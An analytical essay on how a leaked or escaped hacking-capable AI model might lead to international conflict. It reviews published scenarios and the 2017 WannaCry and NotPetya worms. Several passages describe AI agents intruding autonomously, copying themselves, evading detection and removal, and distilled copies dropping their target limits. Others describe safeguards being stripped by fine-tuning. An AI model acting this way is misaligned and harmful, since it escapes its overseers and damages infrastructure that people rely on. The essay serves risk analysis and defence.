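# Scenarios in which a leaked AI hacking model leads to international conflict

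## The chain of events and the terms it needs

Some analysts fear that an AI model able to break into computer systems with little human help could get out of its developer's control, cause serious damage, and push two or more states into a crisis or a war. The claim has six links, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. Capability: a model can carry out an intrusion of many steps with little or no human help.
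2. Exit: the model, or the use of it, passes out of its developer's control.
3. Use: somebody runs the model against real computers, or it runs with nobody directing it.
4. Damage: the intrusion harms something that a government cares about.
5. Blame: that government holds another state responsible, rightly or wrongly.
6. Response: the government acts against the state it blames, which may answer in turn.

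Some published arguments cover only part of the chain from leak to conflict. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* (April 2026), Goldstein discusses a model that the US developer Anthropic had just declined to release because of its hacking ability. He argues that such models will probably spread whatever anyone does, and that power plants, water systems and hospitals are now in greater danger. He does not explain how one state would come to blame another for the damage, or what it would do next.

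### Capability

On its own, an AI model turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so it can take an action, read the result and choose the next action by itself. An intrusion is a sequence of such steps, which security specialists call a kill chain. A hacking-capable model is one that can complete an intrusion with little or no human help.

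The large developers have set out the level of ability at which they would add safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, these thresholds cluster around two abilities: helping people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an attack from end to end with no person involved. A model with the second ability could start the chain of events without a human attacker, while one with only the first would still have to be used by someone with a motive.

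How well the target defends itself matters too. OpenAI's "High" level includes automated operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Its "Critical" level includes a model that devises and executes new strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. A model at the High level might cripple many companies and town councils. It is less clear whether it could disrupt a well-defended power grid, and a scenario that ends in war probably needs a target that important.

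Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a threshold. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and even a diligent organisation is exposed. Goldstein relays Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos had found thousands, 99 percent of them still undefended when the company announced the model. To use a flaw, an intruder still has to turn it into a working method of entry, reach a machine that has it, and get from there to a valuable target. Anthropic says the model did the first of these steps overnight for engineers with no security training. Defenders can use the same skill to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and Anthropic gave a version of the model to a few dozen organisations for that purpose.

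### Exit

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Source code without the weights does not give anyone the model, though Goldstein supports his prediction that containment will fail by citing 512,000 lines of code that Anthropic accidentally put on the internet in March 2026.

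A model can get out of control in several ways, and the developer can still stop it in only some of them. In a leak, the weights leave the developer without its permission, through theft, an insider or a mistake. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. In unauthorised access, someone uses the model without permission while it still runs on the machines of the developer or a partner. An agent may also stray beyond the limits of a test that its developer is running. A developer that discovers a stray agent or an intruder on its own machines can shut the model off, but it can't do this once the weights are on other people's machines.

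Nobody can recall weights once copies are circulating, because each copy is complete and works without the original. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users. A determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot monitor what happens to the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of central monitoring among the features that set open-weight models apart. After a theft, the developer still has its own files, so it may not notice for some time that anyone else has them.

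Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with attacks, and most of them are lost when the model's weights leak. The filters on questions and answers and the monitoring of suspicious accounts are part of the developer's service, so they do not apply to someone who runs the weights on a private machine. The model's trained habit of refusing is stored in the weights, but whoever holds them can change it with further training, known as fine-tuning. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

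Researchers are trying to make that harder. One approach, unlearning, aims to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Another approach is to leave harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later, though it may weaken useful abilities. For hacking, that loss could be large, since a model that knows nothing about software flaws would make a poor programming assistant. A stolen model might also have no such protection if its developer never expected to release its weights.

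It is uncertain how hard a model would be to steal. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Theft may also be unnecessary. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so an ability that one company withholds may fairly soon appear in a model that is free to download.

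### Use and damage

An intelligence service, a criminal gang seeking ransom, or a curious student might run an escaped model. The model might also act without anyone choosing a target. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, describes a case from July 2026. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion into its infrastructure from start to finish. A few days later, OpenAI announced that the agent ran on OpenAI models, which the company had been testing for hacking ability with their refusals turned down. In February of that year, Bengio and colleagues had written that there were no reports of AI systems conducting end-to-end attacks in the real world.

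The use that worries people most is a model that spreads by itself. A worm is malicious software that moves from machine to machine without human action; IEEE's *Worm* contrasts it with a virus, which has to attach itself to an existing file or program. The official US definition, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Worm*, describes a worm as self-replicating, self-propagating and self-contained. The last condition is difficult for AI to meet. An ordinary worm can fit everything it needs into a small file, whereas Bengio and colleagues judged that current models are too large and need too much computing power to travel inside malicious software. Such software can instead call on a model that runs elsewhere, but if a commercial provider hosts that model, the provider can end the attack by closing the account. An attacker with a private copy of the weights avoids this problem, which is one reason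 the way a model leaks matters so much to what follows.

An intruder inside a system can spy, disrupt or destroy. Spying means copying information while leaving the system running. Disrupting means stopping a system for a time, after which the owner can restore it. Destroying means wiping data beyond recovery or breaking physical equipment. WannaCry and NotPetya, worms that spread in 2017 with the help of leaked US intelligence tools, are the usual examples of disruption and destruction reaching far beyond the first victim.

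Ordinary vocabulary blurs these differences. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a cyberattack as a malicious attempt to gain access to a system, for example to "steal or destroy information", so the word covers both the theft of a mailbox and the wiping of a bank's data. Goldstein moves within two sentences from finding unknown flaws to sabotaging airports, hospitals and energy supplies, although the gap between them is considerable. A spy needs access and some patience, while a saboteur who wants to wreck a turbine has to know how it and its safety systems behave. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom Goldstein quotes, would see a smaller gap because, in his view, such facilities are highly vulnerable. Many have gone years without updates, and their operators cannot easily change this. Both points can be true if entry is easy and lasting destruction is hard. A scenario therefore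 has to specify which of the three its model achieves.

### Blame and response

Attribution means finding out who is responsible for an attack, and sometimes announcing it. Investigators may reach a private conclusion that their government never publishes, or a government may make an accusation before the investigators are sure. With an escaped model, attribution also involves finding out who ran the model, who built it and who let it out, and the answers could lead to three countries. If a criminal in one state uses a model that spies from a second state stole from a company in a third, the victim could blame any of the three, and its existing quarrels may influence the choice. In the Hugging Face case, the first public account described the attacker only as an autonomous agent. The company behind the agent identified itself days later, which a state hiding an operation would not have done.

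Poor attribution does not always make conflict more likely. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, victims might make more false accusations, or they might accuse nobody, in which case the chain stops at the fifth link.

Escalation is a state's move to a more serious form or level of conflict. A government may escalate on purpose, to force the other side to back down. Escalation is inadvertent when a state does something it considers modest but the other side considers grave. Hacking can easily cause this, because an intruder reading files in a power company's network may look much the same to the defender as one preparing to cut off the power. A model that nobody is directing makes the problem worse, since there may be no intention for the defender to discover.

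"Conflict" can refer to three levels of severity. The mildest is a diplomatic crisis, with public accusations, expelled diplomats and perhaps sanctions. The next is an exchange of cyberattacks, in which each government orders operations against the other's systems. The most serious is armed force, such as missiles, troops or a blockade. If a leaked model steals a ministry's files and three diplomats are expelled over it, all six links in the chain are complete, but few people would be very worried. We can infer little about the likelihood of armed force from evidence that a diplomatic crisis like this is likely.

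### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a way events could go, whereas a forecast gives the probability of an outcome, so later events can show whether the forecaster tends to be right. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe several courses AI could take up to 2030 (progress levels off, slows, holds steady or speeds up sharply) and call them all plausible without saying how likely each one is. These are scenarios, so it would be a mistake to read the most dramatic one as a prediction.

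The difference matters for a chain with six links, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the six links' probabilities, each assuming that the earlier links have held. As an illustration, if every link has an 80 percent chance, the whole chain has about a 26 percent chance. At 50 percent per link, it has about a 1.6 percent chance. The overall risk of a crisis may be higher than the risk from one scenario, because other routes may lead to the same crisis. The risk may also recur. A 1.6 percent chance each year, if the years are independent, comes to about 15 percent over ten years.

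Developers write scenarios to plan and test safeguards rather than to predict events. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that they start from the most severe outcomes and then specify the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. A developer can then concentrate its safeguards at the stage where an attacker would most need an AI model's help, and use the scenario to test them. The forum asks developers to state their assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources so that others can check whether the scenario is realistic. Because the method starts from the worst outcomes, the severity of its scenarios is not evidence that they are likely.

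### Evidence for each link

Laboratory tests are the most direct evidence of capability. Researchers run many of them on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. A range may lack the alert defenders and unexpected events of a real network, so test results need to be checked against records of real intrusions. Those records are also the best evidence of use, since they show who runs such models and for what purpose. The evidence of exit is the record of leaks, thefts and releases, but a successful theft may stay secret.

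History is most useful for understanding the damage. In 2017, others used a state's leaked hacking tools to cause harm, although people, not an AI model, chose the targets and wrote the worms. The same episode is relevant to blame, because governments had to decide whom to accuse and whether to do so in public.

Response is the hardest link to test because no state has gone to war over an escaped model. Research on past cyber conflict shows how governments responded to attacks by people. Tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis, can include an AI model, but the participants know that nobody will die if they choose badly.

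## Written scenarios and what they assume

Several authors have described, step by step, how a hacking-capable model might lead to a disaster or a clash between states. Their scenarios begin differently. In some, a government loses control of its own weapon. In others, a rival steals a company's model or the company publishes it, and in the oldest scenario nothing leaks.

### A government that keeps control

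The oldest scenario, written in 2022, describes an idea called Cyberwar 2.0. In it, a hypothetical AI finds software flaws much faster than people can, takes over phones and computers at their deepest level, and hides there so well that nobody can detect or remove it. A state with such a tool would have little reason to black out cities in this scenario, and would leave the electricity and the internet on so that it could watch the population through their phones.

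The attacker first gathers messages, recordings and locations until it knows who matters in the target country and what would frighten them. It then cuts selected officials off from their services, making this look like ordinary faults. It uses chatbots to threaten people individually and sends fake orders in the names of leaders whom nobody can reach any more, while collaborators take over the important posts. The scenario's example is a Chinese takeover of Taiwan that happens without a declaration of war and that most Taiwanese would not notice at the time.

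In this scenario, the attack is itself the conflict, so no accident or misunderstanding is needed to start one. The attack draws hardly any response, though. The attacker plants false clues that point to criminals or an innocent country. The author thinks nuclear retaliation without proof is unlikely, but allows that fear could still drive states close to nuclear war.

The scenario depends on attackers having a lasting advantage over defenders, an assumption the author states openly. But the author also proposes a defence in which devices run only programs on a list of known ones, and expects that software updates could introduce it at once. If that worked, the advantage would not last. The scenario also assumes that a population would give in to automated threats, and that none of a huge number of hidden intrusions would give the operation away.

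The discussion of blame is the part that applies most directly to a leak. If a state builds a tool that plants false clues, anyone who later obtains it can use it to frame someone else. The author asks what the great powers would do if a rogue state passed such malware to criminals, but does not answer.

### Weapons that slip their limits

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt described four disasters that might follow from a model of about 2030, which he imagined would be superhuman at hacking, plan as well as a person and be able to copy itself. One begins when a government uses the model to attack a large but clearly bounded target, much as North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. To search for more targets, the model runs copies of itself on the machines it has broken into. Because those machines vary in power, its makers have trained it to produce smaller versions of itself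 by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

Because the imitation is imperfect, some of the small versions lose the restriction to the chosen target but keep the tendency to copy themselves. They spread faster than the restricted versions, soon outnumber them, and eventually infect a large share of the world's computers and phones. Attempts to rebuild fail because the model keeps finding new flaws, even in devices whose owners have fixed all the old ones, and people permanently lose the use of digital technology.

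The story ends there, with no accusation and no war, even though one government launched the attack and all the others are among its victims. Steinhardt gives no reason to think that the victims would find out who was responsible, or that they would fight about it rather than work together to get their computers back. Armed forces that had lost their networks might also struggle to attack anyone.

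Steinhardt puts the probability that "something like" each of his four scenarios is possible at between 3 and 20 percent. The estimate assumes that a model with all those abilities exists, and it concerns whether such a disaster could happen, not whether it will. It covers a family of similar stories because he considers each exact story too specific to be likely. The disaster in this case is the loss of digital infrastructure, so the range does not measure the probability of war.

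He ranks this scenario as one of the two most plausible of the four, though looking into hacking in detail somewhat lowered his estimate of the danger. A security researcher he consulted gave very wide margins of error for how many machines such an attack could reach. The researcher pointed to Slammer, a worm that infected a great many computers very quickly, but thought security had improved since. Infecting a large fraction of the world's computers may no longer be possible, or a strong enough attacker may still manage it. It is harder to accept that the loss would be permanent, because that requires defenders never to get comparable help from AI in finding flaws, but Anthropic gave a version of Claude Mythos to defenders before anyone else.

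Steinhardt doesn't explain why a government would take such a risk. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, offer two motives. The first is coercion, since a state could pressure another by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. The second is what they call a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys the state's leadership or cuts the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Because each state fears that its rivals will deploy these agents first, all of them are tempted to deploy their own before testing them properly.

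A state could lose control of an agent that goes wrong after deployment or breaks out while its makers are still developing it. In either case, the agent spreads copies or pieces of itself across machines in many countries. When defenders remove some of them, the rest keep running and replace them. Dubber and Lazar suggest that removing such an agent permanently could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. A leak could start the same process elsewhere, because in their view whoever obtained the weights could reconstruct the agent without the rest of the system.

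Their case for capability is fairly strong. They go through the seven stages of an intrusion and find AI tools that can already do, or nearly do, all but the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with its access. They wrote in 2025, and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 makes the remaining gap look smaller, although breaking into a software company still falls short of sabotaging a power grid.

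The case for damage on a global scale is weaker. Dubber and Lazar reject the objection that AI agents are too fragile, arguing that a computer network is easier to navigate than a battlefield because its traffic follows fixed rules and carries labels. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. But each of those worms was only a few hundred kilobytes, whereas the weights of a leading model run to terabytes. They respond to the objection that such large transfers would attract attention by pointing out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies such as the health insurer Anthem without prompt detection. That shows a model could move unnoticed, but it would then have to run unnoticed on powerful machines. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model spread across slow connections would perform badly, and expect engineers to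 need a few years to solve this.

They say very little about what governments would do to one another, beyond warning that an agent used by an unreliable proxy group could bring severe "geopolitical fallout" on the state behind it. The dead hand, a system that retaliates without human approval, may be more relevant to war than they suggest. It could mistake a network failure for an attack, then assign blame and respond before any official had looked at the evidence.

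### A stolen model

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes a confrontation between states that follows from the loss of a model. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, and its stated aim is predictive accuracy, which places it somewhere between a scenario and a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that they considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

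The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that it has not released. Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to break into other servers, install itself there and avoid detection if it had a reason to. China has less computing power and is falling behind, and its leaders order their spies to steal Agent-2's weights.

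They succeed in February. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, the company tells the White House, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". The US president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do little immediate harm because China has already moved much of its AI computing to an isolated, heavily protected site. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing are urging action against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips that American AI depends on. Chinese proposals for an arms control treaty do not lead to an agreement. As of September, the US has not carried out the planned attacks.

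This sequence skips two links of the chain. China wants Agent-2 to speed up its own AI research, so nobody uses the stolen model to attack a hospital or a power grid, and the theft alone prompts the American retaliation. Attribution is also easy, since investigators see at once that a state was responsible and the White House has no doubt which one. The danger comes from a race in which each side believes that falling behind would be a disaster, so a stolen model with no hacking ability might produce much the same confrontation. Hacking ability does affect how closely the government watches. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, one of the scenario's co-authors predicts intense pressure on governments to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare.

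The theft has more support than most steps in these scenarios. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the main story, estimates that the leading American company will be at about level 3 on RAND's five-level scale at the end of 2026. That is enough to stop criminal gangs but not a foreign intelligence service, and it roughly agrees with the unverified newspaper report about OpenAI and Anthropic. Dean also polled people at AI security workshops in November 2024, and 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from a US company before 2030. The story also depends on Washington finding out quickly, but ten participants in a second poll, in January 2025, gave a 46.9 percent chance that the US government would find out within a month about a theft committed in 2027. Both polls were small, and the participants already work on the problem.

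The assumption of retaliation has much less support. The same ten people gave a 32.8 percent chance that the government would respond to a discovered theft by urgently raising security to the highest level within six months, but Dean reports no question about whether it would strike back. One question on sabotage was about how large an advantage in hacking the US would need to gain an extra month's lead if the two countries were already in a cyberwar. Dean estimates that American sabotage would slow Chinese AI research by 3 percent in April 2027 and by 40 percent in December, while Chinese sabotage would never slow American research by more than 5 percent. By those estimates, the cyberattacks of early 2027 would be mostly symbolic, though China might still take offence.

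A variant by another writer, the *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), departs from the original story in mid-2026 and ends very differently. Someone publishes a model weaker than Agent-2, and it spreads over rented computers, partly by copying itself. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running without human oversight. About 70 percent of them are trying to earn money, 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare with resources from states that want to hide their involvement, and 3 percent have destructive aims. This last group attacks power grids, water plants and ports. Most of the attacks fail, and poorer countries suffer most.

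China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, as in *AI 2027*, and the US responds by sending copies of the model to conduct operations autonomously. An employee at a cloud company notices one, extracts its weights and sells access to it. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run the model.

This scenario leads to less conflict than *AI 2027*, even though more people have the model and states are using it under cover. Constant crises give the US and China a shared problem and keep up the political pressure to cooperate, and the world ends up in two balanced halves under a treaty. Cooperation is no better supported than retaliation, but it is not obviously less plausible, so much of the outcome depends on what a writer assumes about how states respond to the crises.

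### A published model

A hacking model can spread without being stolen if the company that built it gives it away. *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, considers what would happen when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. In June 2026, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai had said this would happen by the end of the year. The article imagines a Z.ai model named GLM 6 and describes three scenarios for it.

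On the first path, Z.ai publishes the weights, as it has done with earlier models. Within days, security specialists discover that GLM 6 can find zero-days. It is too large for a home computer, but a criminal syndicate or a terrorist group with enough hardware could run it. Their attacks could hurt Chinese companies most, because American companies have had months to fix their security flaws with the help of Mythos. The US government complains but decides that banning a file anyone can download would be silly, and it presses American companies to publish something comparable. The Chinese government takes no action against GLM 6 but tightens the rules for later models. Neither government treats the release as a hostile act.

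On the second path, Chinese ministries and state companies get the model first and use it to repair their own systems, while the intelligence service looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Other users get a version with strong safeguards months later.

The third path involves the most conflict between states, although it has no leak. Beijing keeps the full model for itself. It avoids attacking the United States, because the country is well prepared and Beijing does not want to provoke it, and attacks weaker targets instead. Hackers get into Paraguay's citizen records, and by early 2027 a frightened Paraguayan government has withdrawn its recognition of Taiwan. European companies in the semiconductor supply chain report many more attacks. Nobody in the scenario retaliates, perhaps because the victims have little to retaliate with.

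Four of the newsletter's writers assigned probabilities to the paths. They gave 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent to the path in which the state keeps the model. The three who gave the lowest estimates put open publication at 45, 20 and 35 percent, respectively. Although these colleagues follow the same news from Beijing, their highest estimate for the state keeping the model is more than four times their lowest, and that decision might be only months away. Estimates for later steps are unlikely to be more reliable, since there is less evidence to base them on.

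### Which links the authors argue for

The table classifies how each scenario treats the six links. "Argued" means the author gives reasons or evidence for the link, "assumed" means the author includes it without either, and "absent" means the author leaves it out.

| Scenario | Capability | Exit | Use | Damage | Blame | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberwar 2.0 | Assumed | Absent: the state keeps the tool | Argued: war becomes cheap | Argued: takeover without destruction | Argued: false clues mislead the victim | Argued briefly: retaliation unlikely without proof |
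| Steinhardt | Assumed | Argued: small copies lose their limits | Assumed | Argued, with doubts | Absent | Absent |
| Dubber and Lazar | Argued | Argued: hasty deployment or a breakout | Argued: coercion and the dead hand | Partly argued | Absent | Absent |
| *AI 2027* | Argued | Argued: theft by a state | Absent: the thief wants faster research | Absent: the theft is the injury | Assumed: culprit obvious | Assumed: sabotage and military moves |
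| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Argued | Argued: publication, then resale | Argued | Assumed | Absent | Assumed: cooperation |
| ChinaTalk, open publication | Argued briefly | Argued | Assumed | Assumed | Absent | Argued briefly: no retaliation |

No scenario contains all six links. Most of the argument concerns capability and exit. Only Cyberwar 2.0 makes a real argument about blame, and it concludes that the victim cannot safely hit back. Joining the first half of one story to the second half of another would complete the chain, but the result might not be coherent. In *AI 2027*, the United States retaliates because it knows who robbed it. If the thief had the kind of tool that Cyberwar 2.0 describes, the United States might not know, and its retaliation would need another explanation.

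### How the probabilities multiply and add up

The links are probably not equally likely, and the last two depend heavily on how the countries involved already regard each other. The example below therefore gives each link its own probability and multiplies them. All the numbers are invented. Each is the probability that a link holds if the links above it have held, given that a hacking-capable model already exists.

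| Link | Invented probability, calm times | Chain so far | Invented probability, existing crisis | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.3 | 30% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Use | 0.7 | 21% | 0.7 | 21% |
| Serious damage | 0.2 | 4.2% | 0.2 | 4.2% |
| Blame on a state | 0.3 | 1.3% | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| Armed response | 0.1 | 0.13% | 0.4 | 1.0% |

In calm times, the full chain has a probability of about 0.13 percent, or roughly 1 in 800, although no single step looks far-fetched. The right-hand columns show the same leak when two states are already close to fighting. Each is more likely to suspect the other and to use force, so the last two probabilities rise and the full chain's probability is about 1 percent, eight times the probability in calm times. If a company publishes the model in calm times, making exit certain, the probability rises only to about 0.4 percent.

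Crises are rare but may still account for much of the risk. Suppose a severe crisis is under way a tenth of the time (again an invented number) and leaks are no more common during a crisis. The overall probability is then about 0.21 percent, and nearly half of it comes from periods of crisis.

This kind of calculation can also understate the risk, because dividing an event into more steps, each with a probability below one, can make it look improbable. It is also easy to forget that the estimate for each step should assume the earlier steps have already happened. A 0.2 probability of damage might be reasonable for a typical criminal with a stolen model, but people able to steal one from a well-guarded company are not typical criminals, so 0.2 may be too low for them.

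A low probability for one story also leaves out the other stories that lead to the same outcome. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several accounts of what would happen if a later OpenBrain model escaped and copied itself freely, and its author says the comparison is not meant to pick the most plausible one. The probabilities of stories that could not happen together add up, so ten of them, each as unlikely as the calm-weather chain above, would have a combined probability of about 1.3 percent.

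When scenarios overlap, their combined probability is less than the sum of their separate probabilities, because a world in which both a spy and a criminal steal the model should count only once. The scenarios may also fail for the same reason. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, most of the scenarios stop at the step where the model causes damage, however it got out.

Adding probabilities across scenarios also works only for scenarios that reach the outcome in question. Steinhardt's scenario and the open-publication path at ChinaTalk add to the probability of serious damage, but not to the probability of war unless someone supplies the missing steps between the two. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the leak brings the two powers closer together, so the more plausible that story is, the less likely a leak is to end in war.

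## The leaked NSA tools behind WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017, two states used hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in attacks that did billions of dollars of damage around the world. Other governments eventually named the culprits and imposed sanctions on them. People did all the work that an AI model does in the scenarios, but the leak led to the same sequence of damage, blame and response.

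### From the leak to the worms

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The most important exploit in the stolen collection, EternalBlue, targeted a file-sharing feature found on hundreds of millions of Windows computers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reconstructs its history from public accounts. NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. The agency had EternalBlue by 2012 and used it for spying for at least five years.

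A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the tools before 2017 and sold or published them in stages. In early 2017 the NSA told Microsoft about the flaws they exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the tools, on the internet. Computers with the patch were already safe, but many organisations had not installed it.

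WannaCry struck on 12 May, encrypting the files on each computer it reached and demanding a ransom. In about seven hours it infected some 230,000 machines, including many in English hospitals. Then Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, paid a small fee to register a gibberish web address he had found in the worm's code. WannaCry turned out to check that address and stop encrypting files if it got an answer, so registering it ended most of the damage. It is unclear why the worm's North Korean developers included this kill switch. Hutchins suspects from other errors in the code that the worm escaped before they had finished it. The ransom payments came to only about $250,000.

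NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian hackers had begun work on it in December 2016 and may have had the NSA exploits by February, before the public leak. They planted the worm in accounting software used by 80 percent of Ukrainian firms. The worm displayed a ransom demand, probably as a disguise, since victims could not recover their data even by paying.

NotPetya spread only within an organisation's own network, which should have kept most of the harm in Ukraine, where about 500,000 of its roughly 670,000 infections occurred. But many foreign companies had Ukrainian offices connected to the rest of their systems. The worm entered the Danish shipping company Maersk through one computer in Ukraine and nearly wiped everything. A crucial backup in Ghana survived only because a power cut had taken it offline. NotPetya also infected an American hospital network and many companies in Russia itself.

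The cost is hard to establish. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who counted $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and estimated that firms further down the supply chain lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. Competitors probably gained some of that revenue, which would reduce the loss to the whole economy, but the study also leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. A less reliable calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national cost, gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $10 billion for NotPetya and between $1 billion and $4 billion for WannaCry, which may still make them the two most expensive cyberattacks ever.

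### Accusations, charges and sanctions

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. The United States and Britain took more than seven months to formally blame anyone for either worm.

| Attack | Date of response | Step | Months after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | December 2017 | The US, Britain and several allies blame North Korea | 7 |
| WannaCry | September 2018 | The US announces charges and sanctions against a North Korean programmer | 16 |
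| WannaCry | July 2020 | The EU sanctions a North Korean company | 38 |
| WannaCry | February 2021 | The US announces charges against three North Koreans | 45 |
| NotPetya | July 2017 | Ukraine blames Russia | Under 1 |
| NotPetya | February 2018 | Britain, the US and several allies blame the Russian military | Nearly 8 |
| NotPetya | March 2018 | The US sanctions Russian intelligence agencies and officers, partly for election interference | Nearly 9 |
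| NotPetya | July 2020 | The EU sanctions a Russian military intelligence unit | 37 |
| NotPetya | October 2020 | The US charges six Russian military intelligence officers | Nearly 40 |

Both accused governments denied responsibility. No state responded to either worm with armed force.

One explanation is that the damage was too small and too accidental to justify an attack in response. WannaCry was apparently meant to raise money, and much of NotPetya's cost fell on countries Russia had not been trying to hit. Companies lost a great deal but rebuilt their systems, and governments had no obvious military target that would have made up for the losses.

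The delay may also have mattered, because by the time the United States and Britain made their accusations, most victims had long since recovered and there was no ongoing attack to stop. But delay can't explain Ukraine's restraint, because Ukraine accused Russia almost at once. It was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east and had little to gain from a wider war with a much stronger country.

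Fear of the culprit could explain why governments did not respond with force in either case. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so a military strike could have led to far more damage than the worms did. The United States accused North Korea at the end of a year of nuclear and missile tests and open threats of war, but it went no further than condemnation and, later, charges and sanctions. This is weak evidence against the idea that an existing crisis makes an armed response to a cyberattack much more likely. It is weak because a worm that strikes at the height of a crisis may provoke a government more than an accusation made seven months after the attack.

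Embarrassment over the tools' American origin may also have encouraged restraint. Three days after WannaCry appeared, Vladimir Putin publicly traced it to US intelligence agencies. Washington still accused and punished the people who had used the exploit, and its allies joined in without holding the NSA responsible. It is unclear from the record which of these explanations mattered most, because they all predict the same restraint. Research on cyber conflict also finds that restraint is the usual pattern.

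### How much worse the worms could have been

If the damage in 2017 was too small to provoke a war, a larger attack might provoke one. Halstead and Righetti compared several rough methods and estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion that year.

One method is to imagine WannaCry with no kill switch and no patch. The number of infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, the worm would have infected 24 million computers after eight more hours, causing $210 billion of damage, and all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers after 13 hours, at a cost of $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti think the higher figures are much too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines, and owners disconnect their systems when they hear about it. A company that has already had to stop work also loses little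 more when the rest of its computers fail.

Two other methods scale up Ukrainian officials' claims about NotPetya to the whole world. The minister claimed that Ukraine lost 0.5 percent of its annual output, and the same loss worldwide would have been $408 billion. Another official said the worm destroyed 5 percent of Ukraine's computers. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of replacing the same share worldwide at $25 billion, but their inputs (two billion computers at $500 each) give $50 billion. Neither replacement figure includes lost business.

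The insurer Lloyd's had published its own scenarios in 2019, in which a worm arrives by email, encrypts between 30 million and about 73 million computers, and causes losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. These scenarios are a major reason the final estimate was lowered from the hundreds of billions.

The estimate of $100 billion applies to 2017. Security has improved since then, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. For a worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound and $10 billion as a lower one. These figures cover only economic losses and don't directly measure deaths or the risk of war. But an attack ten times as costly as NotPetya would be unprecedented, and governments' restraint in 2017 is weak evidence of how they would react.

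### The exploit as the bottleneck

In Halstead and Righetti's data, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009, and both appeared within 11 weeks of the leak. They conclude that attackers had previously lacked what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any program remotely, gives at least administrator-level control of the machine, and works against more than 10 million systems. They argue that making one is much harder than all the other work on a data-destroying worm combined.

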